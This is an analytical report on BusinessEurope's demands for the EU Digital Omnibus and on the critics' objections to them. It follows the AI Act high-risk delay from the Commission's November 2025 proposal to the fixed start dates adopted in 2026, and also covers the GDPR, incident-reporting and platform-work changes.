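# BusinessEurope and the EU Digital Omnibus: support, demands for deeper cuts, and the critics

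## BusinessEurope and what it asked for before November 2025

BusinessEurope is a confederation of national employers' federations that lobbies European Union institutions from Brussels. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. BusinessEurope was among the package's supporters but wanted it to go further. Digital-rights groups, consumer groups and trade unions objected to much of it. Most of the arguments on both sides were already in print by October 2025.

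Federations from the six founding member states created the organisation in 1958. According to BusinessEurope's *What we do*, it now has 42 member federations from 36 countries, some outside the EU. The EU recognises it as a social partner, which means it represents employers in the formal European dialogue with trade unions and can negotiate agreements with the European Trade Union Confederation.

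It is less clear how many companies BusinessEurope represents. The federation has claimed to speak for more than 20 million enterprises, and now gives the number as 25 million on its home page. A 2014 study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, confirmed at least 3.8 million affiliated firms, with 60.1 million workers. That figure is old, but growth in membership can hardly explain the gap. The larger number is probably closer to a count of all European businesses than of firms that belong to a member federation.

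### The laws behind the dispute

An EU law begins with a Commission proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, can both amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when they agree on the same text. In Brussels they are called the co-legislators. The procedure can take years. The Commission proposed a directive on platform work in 2021, for example, and the co-legislators adopted it in October 2024. Changing a law requires the same procedure, so the Commission cannot postpone a date set in a law on its own. It has to propose an amendment and get both co-legislators to agree. People in Brussels call such a postponement "stopping the clock".

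The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs how organisations may handle personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Among other things, they must report data breaches to a supervisory authority within 72 hours and write a data protection impact assessment before using data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems are subject to the strictest requirements short of a ban, including rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

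Annex I of the Act lists product-safety laws on goods such as machinery, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 of these laws in *High-risk AI systems*. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment. For these uses, a provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

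The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the original start dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The co-legislators have since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply.

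The Act describes the high-risk duties in broad terms, and harmonised standards are meant to specify what counts as, say, adequate human oversight. The European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". An authority that doubts the system then has to prove its case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies may comply without the standards, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

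### The case for more time

BusinessEurope set out its demands on 17 July 2025 in a table of 29 complaints about EU digital law, each with a remedy. Its biggest request on AI, in *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), was to extend the deadlines for Annex I and Annex III "by at least 24 months". That would have moved them to August 2029 and August 2028 at the earliest. It also wanted a grace period for implementing the code of practice on general-purpose AI.

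Its argument was about timing. The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the first high-risk duties were to start that August. Companies would have had six months to read the guidelines, work out which of their systems were high-risk and adapt them. Energy companies would have had less time, because a separate directive gave member states until July 2026 to identify their critical entities. That left about a month to find out which AI systems the rules would cover.

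This reasoning fits Annex III better than Annex I. Makers of regulated products had until August 2027, a year and a half after the guidelines were due. Yet BusinessEurope asked for the same 24 months for them and mentioned only the August 2026 date. It was right to worry about the guidelines, as the Commission was still consulting on a draft in May 2026, three months after the legal deadline.

Other business groups put more weight on the standards. The German digital industry association Bitkom asked for the same 24 months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, arguing that the standards were coming too slowly to be useful. Euronews (2025) reported in April that CEN and CENELEC had delayed the standards from August 2025 to 2026. By October the two bodies had decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the earlier round of national comments and voting goes well, which CEN-CENELEC's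 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional and temporary measure.

Company chiefs had asked for more than BusinessEurope two weeks before its paper came out. On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business alliance led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". Its signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and Philips. Press reports at the time counted between 40 and 50 names; the list now has 58. The chiefs wanted to postpone the legal duties on general-purpose models as well as the high-risk rules, where BusinessEurope sought a grace period only for the voluntary code. They had a fair complaint about that code, which was due in early May. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’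 AI* (2025) noted that it had still not appeared a month before the duties began. But the chiefs also wanted the pause to leave time "for further simplification of the new rules".

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He did leave room for a later start for the code of practice. A delay to the high-risk rules was perhaps still possible too, since Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told Politico that a decision on them would depend on whether the standards were ready. When BusinessEurope asked for its 24 months on 17 July, the Commission had publicly ruled out such a delay less than two weeks before.

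### The case against stopping the clock

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent the Commission their own letter, the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, drafted it with the consumer organisation BEUC and two other associations. The signatories wrote that they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and they asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

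They also distrusted the promise that changes would stay small. In their view, the Commission's first omnibus of 2025 had badly weakened corporate sustainability laws, and "targeted" amendments could do the same to the AI Act. The European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared that first omnibus. The company chiefs had given them some reason to be suspicious by asking for a delay and a rewrite at the same time.

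The signatories wrote that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards, so industry could hardly cite the delay as a reason to wait. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based network of 21 national groups, repeated the charge in October. Both cite research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on companies' influence over the standards, but neither cites a source for who delayed them. Even if the charge is true, a small manufacturer that never sent anyone to a drafting committee still lacks the standard.

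Liberties argued more fully against a pause in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), its reply to a Commission call for evidence. It said that postponing the Act's duties would also postpone its protections, because developers would go on bringing AI systems to market without checks such as the assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. A delay would also penalise the providers that had taken the Act seriously and make the law less certain. By legal certainty, businesses meant knowing what a rule requires before it applies, while the critics meant keeping to the dates already set in law.

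Liberties argued that the EU should keep adopting the missing standards while it enforces the Act. Companies would still lack the standards they need to check their compliance in August 2026, which was industry's complaint. The rights groups' stronger argument is probably that the people whom high-risk systems assess bear the burden of delay, a burden that neither BusinessEurope nor the company chiefs discussed.

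### What counts as high-risk

BusinessEurope also wanted a narrower high-risk category. Its example was the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers connected devices. For some requirements, the directive lets a manufacturer certify its own product if it follows harmonised standards, and otherwise requires an outside assessment. BusinessEurope argued that a product built to the standards does not need the outside assessment, so it fails the second condition of the Annex I route and is not high-risk. The Commission held that an AI system of this kind is high-risk whether or not standards exist or the manufacturer applies them. BusinessEurope asked the Commission to change this view before it became a precedent for other products.

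The Commission disagreed. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat self-certification under mandatory standards as another form of enhanced scrutiny. On this view, a manufacturer's choice of procedure does not determine how the AI Act classifies its product. The Commission also relied on the 2025 toy safety regulation, in which the co-legislators spelled out the same rule for toys. The wording of Article 6 gives BusinessEurope some support, since a company that may certify its own product is not obviously "required" to go to anyone else. The purpose of the high-risk category and the example of toys favour the Commission. The question does not arise for many household devices. A smart thermostat that only learns a family's routine, for example, is not a safety component, because its failure means a cold room or a higher bill.

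BusinessEurope also asked for an EU list of critical infrastructure and enough time to certify the AI systems concerned. Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running such infrastructure, but the EU has no common list of what is critical, so the same system could be high-risk in one country and not in another. A list would not in itself remove any duty. A smaller demand was to let providers design the plans they must follow to monitor high-risk systems after sale, instead of using a Commission template.

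Liberties feared any narrowing of the category, mainly in Annex III. It worried that wider exemptions there could free tools that rank or score people from oversight, on the grounds that they only influence a decision a human formally makes.

### One incident, several reports

The first entry in the BusinessEurope paper describes a hypothetical accident or break-in at an energy company. The company must report it under the directive on the resilience of critical entities. If the event also compromises data and the integrity of the service, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires a first notice within 24 hours and a more detailed one within 72 hours. If the cause was a known weakness in a product built into the company's systems, the company must alert the manufacturer, which must file its own report within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. If personal data leaked too, the GDPR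 gives the company 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

BusinessEurope complained that these reports repeat much of the same information to different authorities and occupy the people who should be fixing the breach. It proposed a "once-only" rule, under which one report to one competent authority would satisfy all these laws. It also wanted companies to be able to refuse to file an interim report if the authority could not use it to limit the damage. The federation did not estimate how often these reports coincide or what that costs, though the laws' deadlines clearly overlap.

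Liberties opposed a similar request from ITI, a technology trade association, to streamline the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with the GDPR's reporting duty. Liberties argued that when different authorities enforce different laws, the provider should inform each of them, because otherwise the authorities have to rely on one another for the information. A once-only system would have to address this objection, because if the first authority fails to pass the report on, the others never learn of the incident.

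### Algorithms at work

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use software to assign tasks, set pay and suspend accounts. BusinessEurope complained that the AI Act, the GDPR and the 2024 Platform Work Directive all govern these systems. It asked for a single risk assessment that would count under all three laws, and for the directive's requirements to be cut back closer to the GDPR's.

Some of those cuts would be substantial. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from predicting whether they will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. BusinessEurope asked to "limit prohibitions" in that article without specifying which ones, though it said the ban on biometric checks was stricter than the GDPR. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated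 decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. BusinessEurope wanted to limit that article to what the GDPR already grants, essentially an individual's right to contest an automated decision and have a human review it.

The federation also asked the EU to end platforms' duty to hand over their data protection impact assessments. BusinessEurope described this as a duty towards workers and their representatives, but the directive names only the representatives. It argued that these assessments are long technical documents, that the GDPR does not require companies to share them, and that platforms would face two regimes for one document. But the Commission had proposed the directive because people who work under automated systems often cannot find out how the algorithms work or how their own behaviour affects the decisions, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's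 *Considerations on COM(2021)762*. Without the assessment, representatives would lose the platform's own account of the risks. They would still receive information under Article 9 on the data and main parameters that a system uses, but BusinessEurope wanted to trim that article too.

Liberties cited the BusinessEurope paper when it discussed overlapping assessments. It argued that the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment differs from the GDPR's in form and scope, so completing one should not excuse a company from the other. In these entries BusinessEurope treated the GDPR as the model newer laws should follow. In July 2025 it asked for hardly any change to the GDPR itself, apart from breach reporting and easier sharing of data on fraud.

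## The November 2025 proposal and the first reactions to it

On 19 November 2025, four months after BusinessEurope published its list, the Commission proposed much of what the federation had wanted on AI and incident reporting. It also proposed GDPR changes that BusinessEurope had hardly asked for. The package consisted of three proposed laws, a strategy paper and a public consultation.

One of the proposed laws, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act. As the European Commission's *Digital Package* sets out, it would:

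- postpone the high-risk rules until standards and other support are ready, by at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I;
- give generative AI systems already on the market six more months to mark their output as machine-made;
- replace companies' general duty to ensure "AI literacy" among staff with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage it;
- drop the Commission's template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale;
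- end the registration of systems that work in a high-risk area but that the provider judges not to be high-risk;
- extend some of small firms' lighter duties to "small mid-caps", companies with up to about 750 employees;
- let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias;
- give the Commission's AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models, and of AI in very large platforms;
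- widen real-world testing and create an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised test environment, from 2028.

The other amending law, the data omnibus, touches many more laws. It would:

- specify when coded data stops being personal data for a company that cannot identify the people in it;
- confirm that developers may train and run AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh;
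- let companies refuse, or charge for, abusive requests from people for their own data;
- limit the reporting of data breaches to authorities to cases of likely high risk;
- excuse low-risk businesses from sending privacy notices to people who probably have the information already;
- create a single online entry point for incident reports under five EU laws;
- allow cookies without consent for purposes such as visitor statistics, and let users refuse all others with one click or through their browser;
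- merge several data-sharing laws into the Data Act and loosen its rules on switching cloud providers;
- repeal most of a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat their business users.

The third proposed law would create the European Business Wallet, a digital tool that companies could use to prove their identity, sign documents and deal with authorities anywhere in the EU. Public bodies would have to accept it within two years, but its use would be optional for companies. The Data Union Strategy contains plans to make more data available for AI, for instance through "data labs" that help small firms find and use data sets. With the digital fitness check, the Commission opened a consultation on the combined effect of EU digital rules, which could lead to more amendments before the Commission's term ends in 2029.

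The Commission's proposal to drop the monitoring template matched an entry in BusinessEurope's July table. The proposal only partly met BusinessEurope's demand on incident reporting. BusinessEurope wanted companies to send one report to one authority. Under the proposal, they would fill in one form, which would still go to every authority that receives a report today. This also partly meets Liberties' earlier objection to combined reporting.

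### How the Commission estimated the savings

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a headline figure of up to €5 billion saved in administrative costs by 2029. Through all its simplification work, the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses, and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by the end of 2029, which means cutting €37.5 billion from recurring costs. It now credits the digital omnibus with saving €1.2 billion a year, about 3% of that amount.

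The business wallet is estimated to save up to a further €150 billion a year, four times the whole target. The estimate is based on every company in the EU adopting the wallet, which is voluntary.

The calculations for the two omnibuses are in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). These are the largest items for businesses:

| Measure | Estimated saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
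| Cloud contracts exempt from switching rules | €1.016 billion, once | No need to renegotiate existing contracts |
| Fewer cookie banners | €820 million a year | Half of 4.1 million websites drop their banner, at €400 each |
| No AI literacy duty | €223 million a year | 222,750 companies that use AI, at €1,000 each |
| Later high-risk rules | €68–204 million a year | Compliance costs 34% more without standards |
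| Changes to the GDPR | No figure | Staff considered the savings impossible to calculate |

The €5 billion total combines one-off savings with three years of annual savings, taken at the top of each range. Savings on cookie banners make up about half of it. The figure of €400 per website comes from a 2014 estimate, adjusted for inflation. It is plausible, since small firms told the Commission they spend between €100 and €2,000 a year. But the Commission simply assumed that half of the websites would drop their banners.

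The estimate for the AI delay is weaker. The 34% comes from 44 responses to a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance. The total also counts the saving for three full years, although all the high-risk rules would have applied by August 2028. There is no estimate for the GDPR changes, the most disputed part of the package.

### BusinessEurope's welcome

Markus Beyrer, BusinessEurope's director general, responded the same day in *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), calling the package an important signal that the Commission recognised overregulation as a persistent burden. He praised the flexibility on the AI Act, the simpler reporting and "some legal clarity around GDPR interplay". He said these measures "must be strengthened and fully implemented", but not how, and urged the co-legislators to persist. He saw potential in the wallet, though BusinessEurope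 had yet to examine it or the data strategy in detail. He also asked for "a constant stream of similar burden reduction measures over the coming months".

Beyrer said the package met long-standing demands from European business owners and was "about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure". He did not name anyone who had claimed otherwise, but the accusation was widespread in Brussels that week. The Trump administration had criticised the AI Act and the EU's platform laws, and had used trade talks to press the Commission to remove rules it considered too restrictive for American companies, according to the news site PYMNTS. On launch day, campaigners drove billboards around the city urging Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to stand up to Trump and Big Tech, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack'* (2025).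 The Greens in the European Parliament accused the Commission of seeming to give in to both. Thierry Breton, a former commissioner for digital policy, said nobody was fooled about the "transatlantic origin" of such attempts, according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*.

American pressure certainly existed, but it is much harder to show that this pressure produced the package. Even noyb, a privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems and one of the harshest critics, wrote in *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the source of the pressure was unclear and that the only "paper proof" pointed to Germany. Beyrer's account of the AI delay is well supported. In July, European company chiefs had publicly asked for a longer delay, and Germany and France both backed a one-year postponement.

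His account fits the GDPR changes less well. BusinessEurope attended a Commission meeting on the GDPR on 16 July 2025, where participants generally called the law balanced and warned against a general reopening. Some industry representatives asked for targeted amendments, but BusinessEurope requested few in its paper published the next day.

### Loss of rights

Critics responded before the Commission published the official text. After drafts leaked, 127 organisations published an open letter on 13 November, according to ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025). A later version, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), has 133 signatories, including the European Public Service Union and the Austrian Trade Union Federation. The signatories warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and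 asked the Commission to stop reopening the GDPR, the AI Act and the ePrivacy rules, which protect people's devices and communications.

The signatories' most concrete point on AI concerned the public database, where providers must register a system even if they use the AI Act's exemption from the high-risk label. Without registration, they argued, providers could exempt themselves in secret. The Commission replied that the burden was unjustified because these systems pose no significant risk. But the provider makes that judgement, and the register lets outsiders question it. The Commission's staff put the cost of registration at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year for the whole EU, which is low enough that the critics have the better argument.

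Amnesty International's example was a Danish system for detecting benefit fraud. In *EU Simplification*, Amnesty adviser Franco (2025) wrote that it used signals such as links to foreign countries and "unusual" living arrangements, and so disproportionately flagged people from migrant backgrounds. Franco feared that the omnibus would let companies certify such systems themselves. This fear is probably misplaced, because a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The case is a better argument against delay, since people flagged by such a system would wait longer for the Act's protection.

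The Commission more or less conceded this. It had said it did not expect its changes to have negative effects on fundamental rights. Tech Policy Press' *Digital rights are on the chopping block in the European Commission's omnibus* quoted and disputed that assurance. Yet the Commission's staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the AI Act's benefits for those rights. They considered the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly and would restrict companies' freedom to conduct business.

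noyb's best example concerned the right to obtain a copy of one's own data. An employee in a dispute over unpaid hours can use it to get the employer's record of the hours worked. noyb argued that the employer could now reject the request as abusive, because the employee's purpose is wages and not data protection. The Commission's staff replied that they had in mind people who, for instance, provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation, and that companies would have to prove the abuse. They also wrote that people could still use the right to protect their personal data. That does not help the employee who wants to be paid.

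The two sides were closer on tracking than their language suggests. The coalition feared that the proposal would weaken the rule that stops companies from reading data on people's phones without consent. It cited an investigation in which commercially traded location data revealed people's home addresses and visits to clinics, and exposed EU officials to spying. The Commission answered that companies would still need consent except for low-risk purposes, and that violations could bring fines of up to 4% of a company's turnover.

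On launch day, EDRi accepted in *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) that most tracking would still need consent. It welcomed the browser setting for refusing cookies, but complained that the setting would apply only after two years and that many media sites would be exempt. noyb found the general direction of the exceptions understandable but the wording far too loose, since a trivial "security purpose" might justify an extensive search of someone's device. The coalition had also responded to drafts. In a longer analysis on 1 December, noyb wrote that the Commission had removed some heavily criticised changes before publication and slipped in others.

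### Lawmaking without a full impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing several options and their effects. For the omnibuses, it published only the staff working document. noyb wrote that the Commission had abandoned minimum standards of EU lawmaking. It said the plan had been to review digital law through the fitness check in 2026, and that the October consultation had suggested the data protection changes would mainly concern cookie banners. Franco objected that nobody had asked how high-risk technologies harm the people subjected to them. He called it preposterous to assume that the EU could cut back laws that protect rights without affecting those rights.

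The Commission defended the amendments as technical and said it had consulted widely. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, and the call for evidence in the autumn drew another 512. The Commission also held focus groups, a survey of small firms and meetings with industry and civil society. noyb therefore went too far when it complained that the Commission had not gathered any evidence.

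The evidence gives the GDPR changes only limited support. The Commission's staff reported a consensus against a general reopening of the law, and most member states were cautious about amending it. It is hard to see a new test for what counts as personal data as a technical adjustment, though the Commission could answer that its amendments were targeted. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, likewise distinguished administrative simplification from "more substantive recalibration of safeguards".

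EDRi also complained that industry had privileged access to the Commission. The staff document lists 45 organisations that had bilateral meetings with officials about the omnibus. Five were digital-rights or consumer groups, including EDRi, noyb and BEUC, and most of the rest were companies and business associations. Beyrer's statement did not mention the missing impact assessment, and BusinessEurope did not address it until 2026.

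### Who benefits

Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, described the proposal as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" in BEUC's *EU’s plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025). BEUC argued that permission to train AI on personal data without consent would most benefit companies that already hold a lot of it, putting European start-ups at a further disadvantage. Schrems added that small firms mainly need less paperwork, but that the new GDPR provisions were so complicated that only large corporations and law firms could exploit them. He also dismissed the right to object to AI training, because people usually do not know which companies are using their data.

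The Commission pointed to its measures for small businesses, such as fewer privacy notices for craftspeople and sports clubs. Its staff noted that legitimate interest would not override the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to obtain consent for some uses of personal data. Beyrer spoke only of European business owners who want to "innovate, grow, and lead globally".

Reyna's claim is too strong for the package as a whole. SMEunited, an association that speaks for small firms, welcomed the AI delay, and its president said small firms needed clear rules and tools before they could start complying, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). EDRi itself expected European corporations to gain significantly too. BEUC's case is much stronger on AI training, and the Commission had no figures to rebut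 it because it had no estimate for the GDPR changes. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for companies such as Google and Amazon, supported the package and, like BusinessEurope, wanted the Commission to go further.

In December, BEUC's *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025) asked the member states to oppose any further deregulation. Slovenia, Estonia and Austria had already said that the GDPR needed no more amendments for the time being, while Germany wanted more. In the Parliament, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left planned to reject the proposals, the centre-right European People's Party hoped to adopt them quickly, and the liberal Renew group was divided.

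## The delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules, from proposal to law

Unlike the data omnibus, the AI omnibus had a deadline. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, less than nine months after the Commission published its proposal, so the delay had to become law before then to reach companies in time. The co-legislators met the deadline by six days. They kept the latest possible start dates that the Commission had proposed but dropped the condition attached to them.

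### The Commission's conditional start

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes the procedure the Commission proposed for setting the start dates. The Commission would first have confirmed that harmonised standards or other tools for complying with the Act were available. The Annex III rules would have started six months after that decision, and the Annex I rules twelve months after. Without a decision, the rules would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

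If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, a company selling recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 July 2027. If the Commission had confirmed it only in autumn 2027, the company would have had until the latest date, in December.

Missing standards were the main reason for the delay, so the proposal would end it once they arrived. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, counted this conditional start among the proposal's "meaningful steps". SMEunited also wanted start dates tied to standards and official guidance.

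### Why other business groups wanted fixed dates

Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, a BusinessEurope member, argued in *Rebuilding Europe’s Digital Competitiveness through smarter regulation* (2026) that a company cannot easily plan for a date that depends on someone else's later decision. Companies develop products over several years, and they do not control when standards appear or how detailed they are. FEDIL thought the Commission had meant to be pragmatic but had created "a prolonged period of ambiguity".

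The Federation of German Industries (BDI), also a member, objected to the six months' notice. BDI (2026) expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and estimated that implementing even one typically takes at least 12 months. It also complained that the Commission could "unilaterally trigger delays". In fact, a Commission decision could only have brought the start forward from the latest date. The concern about planning still holds, because companies with long product cycles could have had only six months' notice of an earlier start.

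The members wanted fixed dates but disagreed on which ones. FEDIL wanted December 2027 for Annex III and December 2028 for Annex I, each followed by at least 12 months of transition. BDI wanted 24 more months for both, as BusinessEurope had in July 2025. On 17 March 2026, a coalition of 12 national business confederations, including FEDIL, named 2 August 2028 as a realistic date. The coalition also wanted the duties to start only after standards were available, but it did not say what should happen if the standards were not ready by then (B9+, 2026).

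None of these papers can be taken as BusinessEurope's own view. The federation asked for a 24-month extension in July, before the conditional start existed. When it welcomed the package in November, it praised the flexibility but did not comment on the conditional start, and it does not appear to have published a separate paper on the AI omnibus. Its July request implies a fixed extension, but it is unclear whether it would have rejected a conditional one.

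### The joint industry statement of March 2026

Forty-eight business associations sent DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) to the co-legislators on 12 March 2026. BusinessEurope did not sign it, but several of its members did, including BDI and the Finnish and Swedish confederations. Other signatories included the European Round Table for Industry, the chambers of commerce and the carmakers' association.

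They asked the Commission to put the delay into a separate proposal that the co-legislators could adopt quickly. The Commission had done this in February 2025, when it split the postponement of its corporate sustainability rules from the changes to their content, and Parliament approved the postponement on 3 April. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in the Parliament, also thought a "quick fix" could pass within a couple of months. But the delay stayed in the AI omnibus, so anyone who wanted it in time for August had to accept the rest as well. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, had complained in February that this left no time to settle the harder questions.

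The hardest of those was probably how to treat regulated products. Annex I has two sections. Manufacturers of products in Section A, such as medical devices and radio equipment, must meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and those of the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into the product law instead. The signatories wanted to move sectors that already have product-safety laws from Section A to Section B, so that each manufacturer would deal with one set of rules and one set of authorities. They warned of overlapping and possibly conflicting paperwork, although the AI Act already allowed companies to avoid some of the duplication by building its checks into their existing risk and quality systems.

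### What compliance costs

According to the joint statement, a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of €319,000 and then up to €150,000 a year. The signatories took the first figure from the Commission's original impact assessment of the AI Act. They also cited a higher estimate of €600,000, enough to cut such a company's profits by 30–40%. That estimate comes from a March 2025 study for the German AI association and the General Catalyst Institute, which shares its name with the investment firm behind the company chiefs' "clock-stop" letter.

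Niestadt, however, reports that the same impact assessment put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000. The two figures probably measure different things, since documenting one system costs much less than building a quality management system from nothing. If so, the final law removes part of the larger cost, because it lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system previously available only to the very smallest.

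The €600,000 estimate includes more than €200,000 for outside certification. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so a developer of recruitment software would not pay that. The estimate may be realistic for some manufacturers, but it is a poor guide to what a typical small AI company would spend. The Commission's staff conceded that some compliance costs could be higher than originally assessed.

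### Fixed dates replace the condition

The Council agreed its position on 13 March, the day after the industry statement. Two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Both the Council and the committees replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, using the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. CCIA Europe, the technology lobby group, had asked for those dates.

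That left Annex I as the main obstacle. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but could not agree on how to treat regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

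| | Annex III (listed uses) | Annex I (regulated products) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| BusinessEurope's 24-month demand | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2029 |
| Commission's latest dates | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Dates adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The co-legislators granted 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, where BusinessEurope had wanted at least 24 for both.

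The fixed dates gave companies certainty with little downside. If the standards are late, the rules start on the same day as they would have under the Commission's version. If the standards are early, the rules start later than the Commission had proposed, which gives companies more time to comply but makes the people whom high-risk systems assess wait longer for protection.

The co-legislators also restored some duties the Commission had wanted to remove. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though they need not guarantee any particular level. Providers must still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, but with less information than before. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market got four extra months to mark the systems' output, instead of six. The software industry thought the result fell short of the Commission's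 ambition, according to BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026).

BusinessEurope came closer to getting what it wanted on two smaller demands. The Commission will publish a voluntary template for monitoring AI systems after sale instead of a binding one. For radio equipment, the EU regulation confirms that manufacturers may still certify their own products against harmonised standards where product law allows it, even if the product contains a high-risk AI system. However, the system is still classified as high-risk, and BusinessEurope had asked the Commission to drop that classification.

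The law also defines "safety component" more narrowly. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not perform a safety function, though they may still count if their failure would be dangerous.

### Machinery moves to Section B

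The co-legislators moved only one sector, machinery, from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts and that the Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the other Annex I rules. They must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, human oversight, logs and reporting serious incidents. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards.

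Industry called the move a breakthrough. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. This looks too high, because it matches the March statement's estimate for the whole initial cost of compliance. Manufacturers will still have to meet comparable AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation, so they will save only the cost of the duplicated work.

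DIGITALEUROPE was disappointed that medical devices stayed in Section A. Their manufacturers may still get some relief, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission has to identify cases where a Section A product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and may limit the overlapping duties in those cases.

The European Trade Union Confederation, BusinessEurope's counterpart in the social dialogue, feared for workers' safety. Ståhl and Romani (2026) put its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagined a forklift whose AI system should detect a collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. The AI Act has requirements for such cases, but the Machinery Regulation does not yet have an equivalent.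 They argued that standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

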